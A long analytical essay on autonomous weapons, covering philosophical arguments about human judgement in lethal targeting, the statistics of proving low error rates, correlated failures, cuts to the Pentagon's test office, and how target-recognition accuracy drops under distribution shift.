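Asaro argues that killing a person is arbitrary, and so violates the right to life, unless someone has considered whether the killing is justified. That person must weigh the evidence and competing interpretations, and be accountable for the result. An automated process does not do this, so he concludes that nobody may delegate the decision to one. He writes that there is "no measure of performance" at which a machine should replace a human in making determinations about a person's human rights.

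Asaro's example is deciding when a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities and has therefore lost protection. Under ICRC guidance, the act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must intend it to support one side against another. A man who shoots a soldier in self-defence against unlawful violence may meet the first two requirements but not the third. Asaro points out that applying the guidance requires understanding tactics, causes and people's intentions. He concludes that the law gives soldiers a duty to deliberate, which a calculation would not fulfil.

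Asaro also requires the person who approves a target to have training, information and time to think, and to be accountable. The officer who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name from the Lavender list would probably fail this standard, although a human approved every target. Asaro adds that if rushed and badly informed people do no better than machines, the remedy is to improve their working conditions, not to lower the standard.

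He supports his case with a comparison to courts, where a defendant can question a rule and appeal to human understanding. It is weaker in war, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy combatants based on their status, without a hearing. The comparison fits a civilian suspected of taking part in the fighting much better than it fits the crew of an air-defence vehicle.

Asaro's principle is also ambiguous. He wants an informed human decision about the lives at stake "in each and every use of force". If launching the munition is the use of force, a careful commander can satisfy the principle before launch, and the responsibility argument then requires little more than the legal argument. If each strike is a separate use of force, someone must consider the particular crew about to die. That would rule out attacks that the ICRC would allow, such as a strike on an air-defence vehicle in an empty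 desert when supervision is not feasible.

The stricter reading is hard to reconcile with ordinary warfare, since Wood's gunners decide about the trench as a whole, not each soldier in it. But defeating that reading requires showing that approving attacks on all air-defence vehicles in a given area is the same kind of decision, which is harder to show for larger areas.

Anderson and Waxman replied to the worry that nobody could fairly take the blame for a machine's mistake. Asaro is right to separate this worry from his principle, because an army could appoint an officer to take the blame for every strike without anyone having thought about the people killed.

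Some philosophers see nothing new in the problem. MacIntosh (2017) compares deploying a robot with sending a soldier into battle or a police officer on patrol, since in each case we rely on an agent we do not directly control. He thinks morality and law already regulate such relationships well, except for the question of what a given generation of robots can responsibly do. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that near-future machines inherit their goals from people, so they can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. It quotes George Lucas, who held that legality and responsibility belong to the whole system, including its people.

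These replies answer the worry about blame fairly well, since a commander who ignores a known error rate is responsible. If a hidden fault kills someone despite every reasonable check, no one may be to blame, but that can also happen with a guided missile. MacIntosh's comparison does less to answer Asaro, because a deployed soldier, unlike the munition, can still consider the person in the sights and later stand trial for shooting.

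### Acting for the right reasons

The reasons argument comes from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. It is one of two objections they offered that were meant to hold even as the technology improved.

Danaher sets out the first objection from Purves and his co-authors in two premises. The first is that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if people could codify it, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles. The second is that people cannot do so. It follows that a machine cannot exercise moral judgement. To support the second premise, Purves and his co-authors draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that any code of conduct, however subtle, will eventually give an answer that strikes us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement depends on general principles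 at all.

Refuting one premise is enough to defeat this objection, and Danaher attacks the first. With machine learning, programmers do not have to write down the principles, because the software infers patterns from many examples. In theory, engineers might also copy the workings of a human brain. The machine-learning argument looks stronger now than in 2015, since today's language models can generate long discussions of moral dilemmas although nobody gave them a complete moral code. That does not prove that they exercise judgement. Purves and his co-authors could answer that judgement requires consciousness or practical wisdom, but their argument would then no longer depend on codification.

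Their second objection would apply even if a machine always gave the right answer. Its first premise is that someone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons, an idea with roots in the Christian just war tradition. The second is that acting for a reason requires mental states that a machine lacks, such as believing that something counts in favour of an action. On this view, software that selects a launcher because its score exceeds 0.9 does not regard anything as a justification.

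Purves and colleagues illustrate the point with two soldiers. One hates an ethnic group and enlists to kill its members, but only ever shoots lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who follows the rules but cannot appreciate the moral reasons behind them. Most people would be uneasy about sending either soldier to war, even if neither ever broke the law. Purves and colleagues argue that an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath and deserves the same unease.

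A defender could reject the first premise and explain the unease as fear of what such men might do next. Or they could show that a machine can have reasons in the relevant sense, but that would require settling a long dispute in the philosophy of mind.

### Soldiers with bad motives

The most direct reply also uses the example of the hateful soldier. If he attacks a lawful target with proper precautions and no excessive harm to civilians, his hatred does not make the attack unlawful. Judges in cases like Galić's do examine an attacker's state of mind, but they ask what he knew and could reasonably have expected, which is different from asking why he wanted to fight. One reason philosophers have given for leaving right intention out of the law is that motives are hard to know.

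So the reasons argument fails as an account of what the law requires and can stand only as a moral argument. The legal argument is unaffected, because it depends on whether someone properly assessed the attack, whatever their motives, and a commander full of hatred can still do that. Asaro's argument is also unaffected, because the hateful soldier did consider his target, however badly, and a court can question him about it.

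In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), the philosopher Garry Young argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to real soldiers, who are likely but not certain to act for the right ones. He adds that preferring human troops only because of their reasons makes sense only if the troops are ideal. The 2015 paper contains a partial answer. It distinguishes an army that tries to screen out sociopaths but misses a few from one that deploys them in large numbers as a policy, and using autonomous weapons would be a policy. This answers the comparison with occasional bad soldiers, but it doesn't show that having no reason is as bad as having a hateful one.

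Results can also outweigh reasons. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who chooses the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine without moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. Preferring the soldier would mean accepting four times as many wrong targets for the sake of better reasons. Purves and colleagues concede much of this. They regard their objection as a strong reason against autonomous weapons that always applies but can be outweighed, for instance if the machines were morally much better than soldiers. Although the reasons argument sounds absolute, it is less of a barrier than Asaro's, which cannot be outweighed in this way.

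### A task with nothing left to judge

Another reply is that some tasks need no judgement at the moment of the strike. Sparrow, though a critic of these weapons, argues in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) that people who claim a weapon can never distinguish lawful targets tend to ignore the setting. For example, an army can lay even anti-personnel mines around a fixed base, mark them and fence civilians out. In *Robots and Respect* he accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit, although he still finds something ethically wrong with such targeting.

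The legal argument is consistent with this reply, since its conclusion was always that strict limits can make an advance assessment possible. It can still be used to test whether a task really is that limited. A warship's defences against incoming missiles on the open sea may pass that test, but a two-hour search among villages will not. The looser reading of Asaro's principle allows the same cases. The stricter reading still forbids attacking a crewed vehicle, but not shooting down a missile, because nobody is on board.

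The reasons argument is weaker. A commander who sends the munition into an empty desert after enemy launchers may have excellent reasons, and it is unclear why the munition needs its own when nobody expects a cruise missile to have any. Purves and colleagues would answer that an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill, whereas an ordinary missile does not. They accept the odd implication that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would face a moral objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the improved mine selects its victims. They add that sparing the children would count heavily in its favour.

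### If the machine made no mistakes

The legal argument applies almost as strongly to a perfect sorter. If a launcher has a 19 per cent chance of moving in among houses during a two-hour flight, better recognition does not lower that chance. In Danaher's terms, the perfect sorter makes no empirical mistakes, such as taking a crane lorry for a launcher, but it can still make a moral mistake by striking a real launcher when doing so would kill thirty residents.

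A weapon with perfect judgement would recognise the residents, the refugees on the road and the people with raised hands, and would hold fire whenever a reasonable commander would. Its user could be confident that every strike would be lawful without knowing where any of them would fall. Most of the ICRC's practical objections would no longer apply, including much of its case against targeting people. Its claim that people "cannot" delegate these determinations to machines would remain. A defender of the weapon would say that the commander did decide on the attack, and had excellent grounds. A critic would answer that the commander had assessed the machine but not the attack. Article 57 refers to those who "plan or decide upon an attack", which does not clearly settle the matter.

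The worry about blame also disappears, because there would be no unlawful deaths to answer for. Asaro's duty remains, because he never made it depend on results. But it now has to rest entirely on the value of having a person decide, and a family living near the launcher might reasonably prefer the perfect judge to a tired officer. Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers behind the reasons argument, later acknowledged a similar difficulty. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they and Skerker write that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

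Their earlier claim about codification would be irrelevant, since the perfect judge reaches the right answers by definition. The claim about right reasons would still hold in full, because it doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes. But its authors accept that better results can outweigh it, and no weapon would have better results than the perfect judge.

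## How much a test can prove about rare errors

Trials can show only that an error rate is probably below some figure. They cannot show that a weapon has perfect judgement, or even that it sorts vehicles perfectly. To work out how low that figure can go, we use reliability in the software engineer's sense, meaning the chance of avoiding errors over a stated mix of objects. We also assume for now that the test mix matches what the munition will meet in combat.

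### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose the munition has a fixed chance p of raising a false alarm in each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds in the next. The probability of getting through n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, a hundred trials will come out clean 37 per cent of the time, so a hundred clean trials are weak evidence that the munition does better than that. To find the highest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually ask which p would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time:

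(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 100, and after 3,000 it is about 1 in 1,000. The exact calculation for 1 in 1,000 is ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, so a test needs 2,995 error-free trials, which would take about ten months at ten flights a day.

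The 95 per cent confidence attached to this bound means that a munition with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the munition's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Because an unreliable munition can pass by chance, a manufacturer can defeat the test by repeating it until one run produces no errors. After 14 attempts, a munition with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 is more likely than not to have passed at least once.

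A single failure raises the required number to about 4,740 trials, and two failures raise it to about 6,300. Weapons that exceed the standard can also fail the test. A munition that errs once in 2,000 trials has half the error rate the standard allows, but only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. One that errs once in 10,000 would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a manufacturer needs either a weapon much better than the standard or enough trials to allow for a few failures.

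In the munition's own test set, cranes and lorries with long loads caused all nine false alarms. The other 810 objects that were not air-defence vehicles caused none, but that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 3/810, or 0.37 per cent. The munition examines about 392 objects of these other types in a two-hour flight over country roads, so they could cause almost 1.5 false alarms per flight, on top of the 0.8 expected from the cranes and long loads.

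### Where testing runs out

Engineers who build flight-control computers do the same arithmetic with far stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail in at most one of a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

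One possible shortcut is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, removing 23 faults would meet the target, but the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

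Butler and Finelli found that slow systems are easier to test. If a system handles one input a day in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months even for the one-in-a-billion target. The munition shares some of this advantage, because it examines only a few hundred objects in two hours and testers can replay recordings of objects much faster than it would meet them. But Butler and Finelli also point out that testers must establish whether each answer was right, which can take longer than running the software. For the munition, testers would have to find out what was under the netting.

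They concluded that engineers must either lower the requirement to a level that tests can check or stop measuring reliability by experiment. They found neither option appealing. The second means relying on arguments about how the software was designed, or on formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Littlewood similarly held in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

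Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, was less pessimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Because quantification is not always practical, standards are unlikely to require it, so a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

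An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is undemanding compared with the aviation target, but weapons avoid the testing problem only when a force uses few of them. If a force launches 1,000 munitions and each examines 400 objects, the classifier makes 400,000 decisions. To expect fewer than one false alarm in the whole campaign, the force needs a rate below 1 in 400,000, and showing that takes about 1.2 million trials without a false alarm.

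A clean test record also predicts future performance less well than it seems to. If we treat every error rate as equally likely before testing, then after n trials without an error, the chance of another n without an error is only about one half.

### When targets are rare

Trials without a false alarm put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, but a commander also needs to know what proportion of the objects the munition flags will be lawful targets. That depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of lawful targets among all the objects it encounters. Suppose a classifier detects 95 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of everything else. The table compares its results on a test set that is half targets with its results on a road where 20 vehicles in 1,000 are targets.

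| | Balanced test set | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lawful targets | 500 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 475 | 19 |
| Wrongly flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Flagged vehicles that are targets | 95% | 28% |

The classifier performs equally well in both columns. On the road, however, 980 vehicles are not lawful targets and only 20 are, so false alarms outnumber correct detections even though the false alarm rate is low. A munition that dived on the first vehicle it flagged would hit something other than a lawful target nearly three times in four.

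The accuracy figure does not show this. It stays at 95 per cent because the classifier correctly ignores 931 ordinary vehicles, which account for almost the whole score. A manufacturer can truthfully report 95 per cent accuracy from a balanced test, but a commander would be badly mistaken to take this to mean that 95 strikes in 100 will be correct.

For 95 per cent of the flagged vehicles on this road to be targets, the classifier could wrongly flag only one of the 980 vehicles that are not targets. Showing a false-alarm rate that low takes about 2,940 trials on non-target vehicles without a single false alarm. When targets are rare in the field, testing on ordinary traffic matters more than testing on targets, although testers may be tempted to spend the budget on targets because they are expensive to obtain.

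The commander can also raise the base rate. If intelligence narrows the search to 100 vehicles that include all 20 targets, the same classifier flags 19 targets and 4 other vehicles, so 83 per cent of its flags are correct. The software has not changed, which supports Wood's point that reliability depends on the task and the user. The 83 per cent figure also depends on the intelligence being accurate.

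Another remedy is to check each vehicle twice and strike only if the classifier flags it both times. If the two checks were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and 88 per cent of the vehicles flagged twice on the road would be targets. But a classifier that mistakes a crane lorry for a launcher will probably repeat the mistake a second later, which would make the improvement smaller.

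### Errors that repeat

The formula 3/n depends just as heavily on the trials being independent. Suppose testers run 3,000 clean trials, 100 at each of 30 sites. If errors depend entirely on the site's traffic, terrain and weather, the 100 trials at each site count as only one. The testers then have 30 independent results, and their upper bound is about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

Reality usually lies somewhere in between. A standard approximation from survey statistics gives the effective number of trials as

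n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials per site and ρ is the correlation between the results of two trials at the same site, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 275, and the bound is roughly 1.1 per cent. Ten minutes of video of one parked lorry might contain 18,000 frames, but for this purpose it is much closer to one trial than to 18,000.

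The same dependence makes failures cluster in war. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) warned that if weapons of the same type share a fault, large numbers of them could fail at once. He assumed that the weapons work lawfully under most conditions, and examined what happens when they don't.

Suppose a force launches a hundred munitions every day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong object. If the errors are independent, there will be about one wrong strike a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is below one in ten million. Now suppose the errors all come from one type of decoy, which fools every copy of the classifier and which the enemy puts out one day in a hundred. On that day all hundred munitions hit the wrong object, and on the other 99 days nothing goes wrong. The average error rate is 1 per cent in both cases, so the average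 alone cannot distinguish them. A short series of trials would probably miss the decoy.

Scharre measures the danger by how much damage a weapon could do before a person can correct it. An operator who approves each strike may notice the first mistakes and stop, but a hundred munitions already in the air without a communications link will complete their attacks. Launching them in ten waves of ten and checking the results between waves would limit the loss to ten wrong strikes, if somebody can see what the first wave hit.

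UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, adds in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled (a fault in one part immediately affects others). It cites Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles. This suggests that munitions sharing detections by radio would be riskier than ones that fly alone, because one false alarm could redirect several of them. But the argument draws on other industries and gives no failure rate for weapons.

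Using different software in different munitions would help, but less than one might expect. Butler and Finelli examined a scheme in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the majority answer wins. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at one run per second the chance of a wrong majority in any hour is about 1 in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, it could be as high as about 1 in 100. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions of one program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because programmers tend to find the same cases difficult. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures may well fail on the same cases too.

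### Updates

Armies will want to retrain the classifier whenever the enemy changes how its vehicles look. Strictly speaking, the retrained classifier is a new system with no record of error-free trials, because retraining can change how it classifies any object. If the flight trials take ten months and the engineers retrain every month, no version will complete the trials before it is replaced.

Recorded data reduces the problem, since testers can replay thousands of old recordings through the new version overnight. But once engineers have used the failures in those recordings to improve the classifier, a replay without errors shows mainly that they fixed the faults they already knew about. Testers need new recordings to show more than that. They can carry over more of the earlier evidence if they can show that a change affects only a separate component, such as the map that keeps the munition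 away from buildings, and leaves the classifier identical.

An AI agent that keeps information from earlier sessions can change without an update. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that such an agent is not the same system from one week to the next. They write about software that helps commanders, and they exclude ordinary classifiers like the munition's. The issue is becoming practical, though, because in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing throughout its development and use.

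### What testers do instead

No military can run a million independent flights, so testers combine several weaker kinds of evidence. Simulation is the cheapest. A computer can fly the munition over a virtual landscape a million times, but the result applies to the real weapon only as far as the simulation is accurate. If testers repeat 300 of the simulated flights in reality and the results always agree, then by the rule of three the two could still disagree in as many as 1 flight in 100. Without some further argument, a million error-free simulated flights cannot show that the real error rate is much below 1 per cent. Simulated flights are more useful for finding faults, since a single simulated strike on a bus is worth investigating even if the simulation is inaccurate overall.

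Staged trials begin with easy conditions and gradually add difficulty and danger. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) describes an uncrewed American combat aircraft firing a missile over the Mojave Desert as part of a phased programme, with a further validation event planned for December. A rival aircraft made by Anduril had undergone a similar test in July. Staging protects people near the range and lets engineers correct faults early, but it provides very little information about error rates. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one successful firing is compatible with a system that fails 95 per cent of the time.

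Engineers connect such pieces of evidence in an assurance case. Richard and colleagues describe its three parts as claims about what must hold for the system to be acceptable, evidence that bears on those claims, and an argument for why the evidence supports them. For the munition, a claim might be that it raises at most one false alarm per 1,000 objects in open country, excluding the port. The evidence might be 3,000 clean recordings from 30 sites. The engineers would then have to argue that those sites represent the search area, that the recordings count as separate trials, and that the tested classifier is the one in the weapon. A reviewer who disagrees can challenge a specific step.

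Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that a system's behaviour is repeatable and that old evidence stays current. They concluded that AI agents weaken all eight. An agent's errors can also compound, because each step's output becomes the next step's input, so repeated trials of single answers reveal less about a long task. Test results for an agent may therefore satisfy an official procedure without showing how the agent will behave in the field.

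According to the paper, testing can still help developers defend narrow claims if the methods for checking them mature. For example, they might claim that an agent stays within a defined mission, or that it obeys constraints that separate software enforces while the agent runs. The paper also recommends giving evidence an expiry date and making a named person responsible for any remaining uncertainty. These conclusions rest on a review of methods and interviews with experts. The team did not test any agents itself, and it left to later research the question of whether operators can supervise such systems effectively.

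Some evidence about errors in real conditions can come only from monitoring weapons in use, but monitoring counts errors after they have harmed someone. The count is also incomplete. If a force fires 500 munitions and can inspect the results of 200, finding no wrong strikes, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.5 per cent for strikes like those 200. The 300 it cannot inspect were probably deeper in enemy territory, where it also knew least about the residents.

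Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's new programme for autonomous and robotic systems, relies partly on this sort of evidence. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the programme's leaders wrote in October 2026 that competitions, exercises and performance in combat would decide which systems to expand and which to cut. Combat can quickly show that a drone fails when jammed, but it is much worse at revealing rare strikes on civilians, because the unit using the drone may never discover them.

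Someone also has to plan the monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials on six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so it cannot establish how common this gap in planning is.

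### The Pentagon's test office

Someone other than the manufacturer should check that the trials were clean, separate and run on the version that troops will receive. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does much of this work for major American weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over rifles that jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The office reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

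In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the cuts could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight.

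*Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled. A GAO breakdown by area lists 89 posts at the start, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records that the office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some programmes had been cancelled or merged, so weaker oversight does not explain the whole fall.

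GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well, and that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. This warning comes from people affected by the cuts and is weaker evidence than a list of missed faults would be. More concretely, the department ended the office's contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that managed its test data, and staff lost proper access to the data for about two months.

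The gap may matter most for new technology. Many recent weapons go through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, and staff feared that the armed services could use it to avoid some tests. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanding that Hegseth reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

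Congress has pushed back somewhat. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. It also orders a separate team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. By June 2026 the test office was analysing its workload and staffing. At the end of November the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees were still negotiating the defence act for fiscal year 2027, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported.

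The office has removed its annual reports from its public website, including ones that had been available for years, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The risk is plausible, but the department could reduce it by withholding particular details. Without the reports, an outsider who hears that a weapon passed its tests will find it much harder to learn how many trials it went through or how many it failed.

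## How performance changes outside test conditions

Three thousand trials without an error support a claim only about conditions like those in the trials. If testers fly the munition over dry farmland in summer and a force then launches it over snow, the trials reveal very little about its error rate over snow. Engineers call this a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data used to design and test a system and the data it encounters in use.

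Some shifts change only the mix of familiar objects. A commander who moves the munition from a country road to a container port can recalculate its false-alarm rate from the known rate for each type of vehicle. Recalculating is harder when the munition meets objects the testers never tried, because nobody knows the false-alarm rate for them. Suppose the classifier raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of familiar objects but on 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar objects make up 10 per cent of what it meets, they cause about three quarters of the false alarms, and the overall rate is 3.9 per cent.

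In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons and concluded that nobody can fully assure the weapons' reliability, partly because unexpected situations arise in military operations. But more than half of those studies are position papers, so they give little idea of how far performance falls. Recent experiments on target recognition measure the drop directly.

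### Radar images on new ground

Imaging radar builds a picture from radio echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested software that recognises vehicles in these pictures mainly on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. Neural networks now score about 99 per cent on MSTAR. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) investigates how much of that score comes from the vehicles.

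A network trained on the whole images identified 99.1 per cent of the vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained the network again. It still identified 73.3 per cent correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Other researchers had warned since 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground, which lets a network identify a vehicle by the ground around it, much like recognising wolves by the snow behind them.

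*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a newer collection of drone radar images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. In one of its tests, a network trains on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then has to recognise vehicles in a city, a factory site and woodland. Shaya ran this test with whole images, with the vehicles blanked out, and with only the vehicles visible. Random guessing would score 2.5 per cent.

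| What the network received | Accuracy on familiar ground | Accuracy on new ground |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The background helped the network on familiar ground but hurt it on new ground, where removing the background raised accuracy by 8 points. But accuracy on whole images had fallen by 74 points, so reliance on the background explains only a small part of the drop. Buildings and trees, which partly hide the vehicles and change their radar echoes, probably account for much of the rest. Training on more radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, relied on the background even more than Shaya's first network and scored 16.8 per cent on new ground.

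Shaya's paper is a preprint by a single researcher. Its percentages also do not transfer directly to the munition, because telling 40 models of civilian vehicle apart is harder than separating air-defence vehicles from everything else. However, the team that built the newer collection found a similar fall, and its best network reached only 33.6 per cent on new ground. The team also tested other kinds of change, and the table gives its results for SARATR-X.

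| What changed between training and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6% |
| Downward viewing angle | 39.9% |
| Compass direction of the view | 26.4% |
| Surroundings | 19.5% |

The network in the first row trained on about 68,000 images and the others on between 19,000 and 28,000, so part of the drop in performance comes from having less training data. That cannot explain why a new frequency reduced performance only slightly while a new viewing angle reduced it a lot. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a classifier as robust to sensor changes without having tested the changes that matter most.

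Shaya measured the effect of the downward angle more carefully, keeping the amount of training data constant. Networks scored 83 to 89 per cent at the angle they had trained on, but averaged 57 per cent at 15 degrees away from it, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, though more images at every angle might. A munition that circles and then dives sees the same vehicle from many angles, so testers should report its results by angle, and designers could stop it from striking at angles nobody has tested.

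### Infrared and drone video

Infrared cameras detect heat, which varies with the weather, the time of day and whether an engine has been running. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a vehicle detector on infrared drone footage from three collections and tested it on two others. They measured its performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds vehicles, outlines them accurately and avoids false alarms. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the training collections, 50.8 on an unseen collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on an unseen collection filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up.

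When the team added real infrared footage from the two new collections to the training data, the scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3. An army may have no such footage from behind enemy lines, so the team also tried converting ordinary colour footage into artificial infrared. The best mixtures scored 62.4 and 41.6, achieving between 60 and 70 per cent of the improvement from real footage. But one conversion method shifted the vehicles within the picture, which made the detector worse than it was with no local data. Artificial data can narrow the gap, but engineers have to check it against real images, and they still need colour footage of the area.

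*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on new military footage. The team, which included European defence companies, filmed tanks, other armoured vehicles, cars and people at a military site in France and a snowy test area in Norway. The best detector scored 29.3 on a scale like the one above. On a stricter version of that scale, no detector reached 10 for small objects seen from the air. Extra training on civilian drone footage from China raised one detector's score on aerial views from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on ground views from 26.9 to 18.9.

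The team concluded that training on military footage is still crucial. The result makes this plausible but does not prove it, because the team did not train a detector on such footage for comparison. Some of the low scores also came from outlines that left out a tank's gun barrel, an error that would hardly matter in combat. But the test was too easy for a weapon in another way, because it put tanks and family cars into one category, "vehicle", and gave a detector full credit for finding either.

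Local adaptation can recover some of the performance that detectors lose in a new region. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors trained on aerial images of one region do not generalise well to others, and that its adaptation method improved results by 4 to 23 per cent over no adaptation.

Some differences between training and test data do little harm. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), detectors trained on one collection of footage scored 0.701 on another, slightly better than the 0.679 of detectors trained on that second collection, so a good training set can sometimes outweigh a mismatch. In some of the same footage, however, when the contrast of the whole picture suddenly changed, a detector lost a drone that was still visible. *YOLOatr* (2025) claims up to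 99.6 per cent accuracy in recognising vehicles by infrared, and 85.5 per cent in a comparison that apparently used longer ranges than the training data. That is a much smaller fall than in the radar tests, but the researchers did not analyse how accuracy related to false alarms.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs that differ from the training examples. A munition that could do this could fly on when it encountered an unfamiliar object, instead of acting on an unreliable classification. One common method treats low confidence as a warning. Another compares the network's features, the internal measurements it uses to compute its answer, with those of the training examples and gives a warning if they are far apart.

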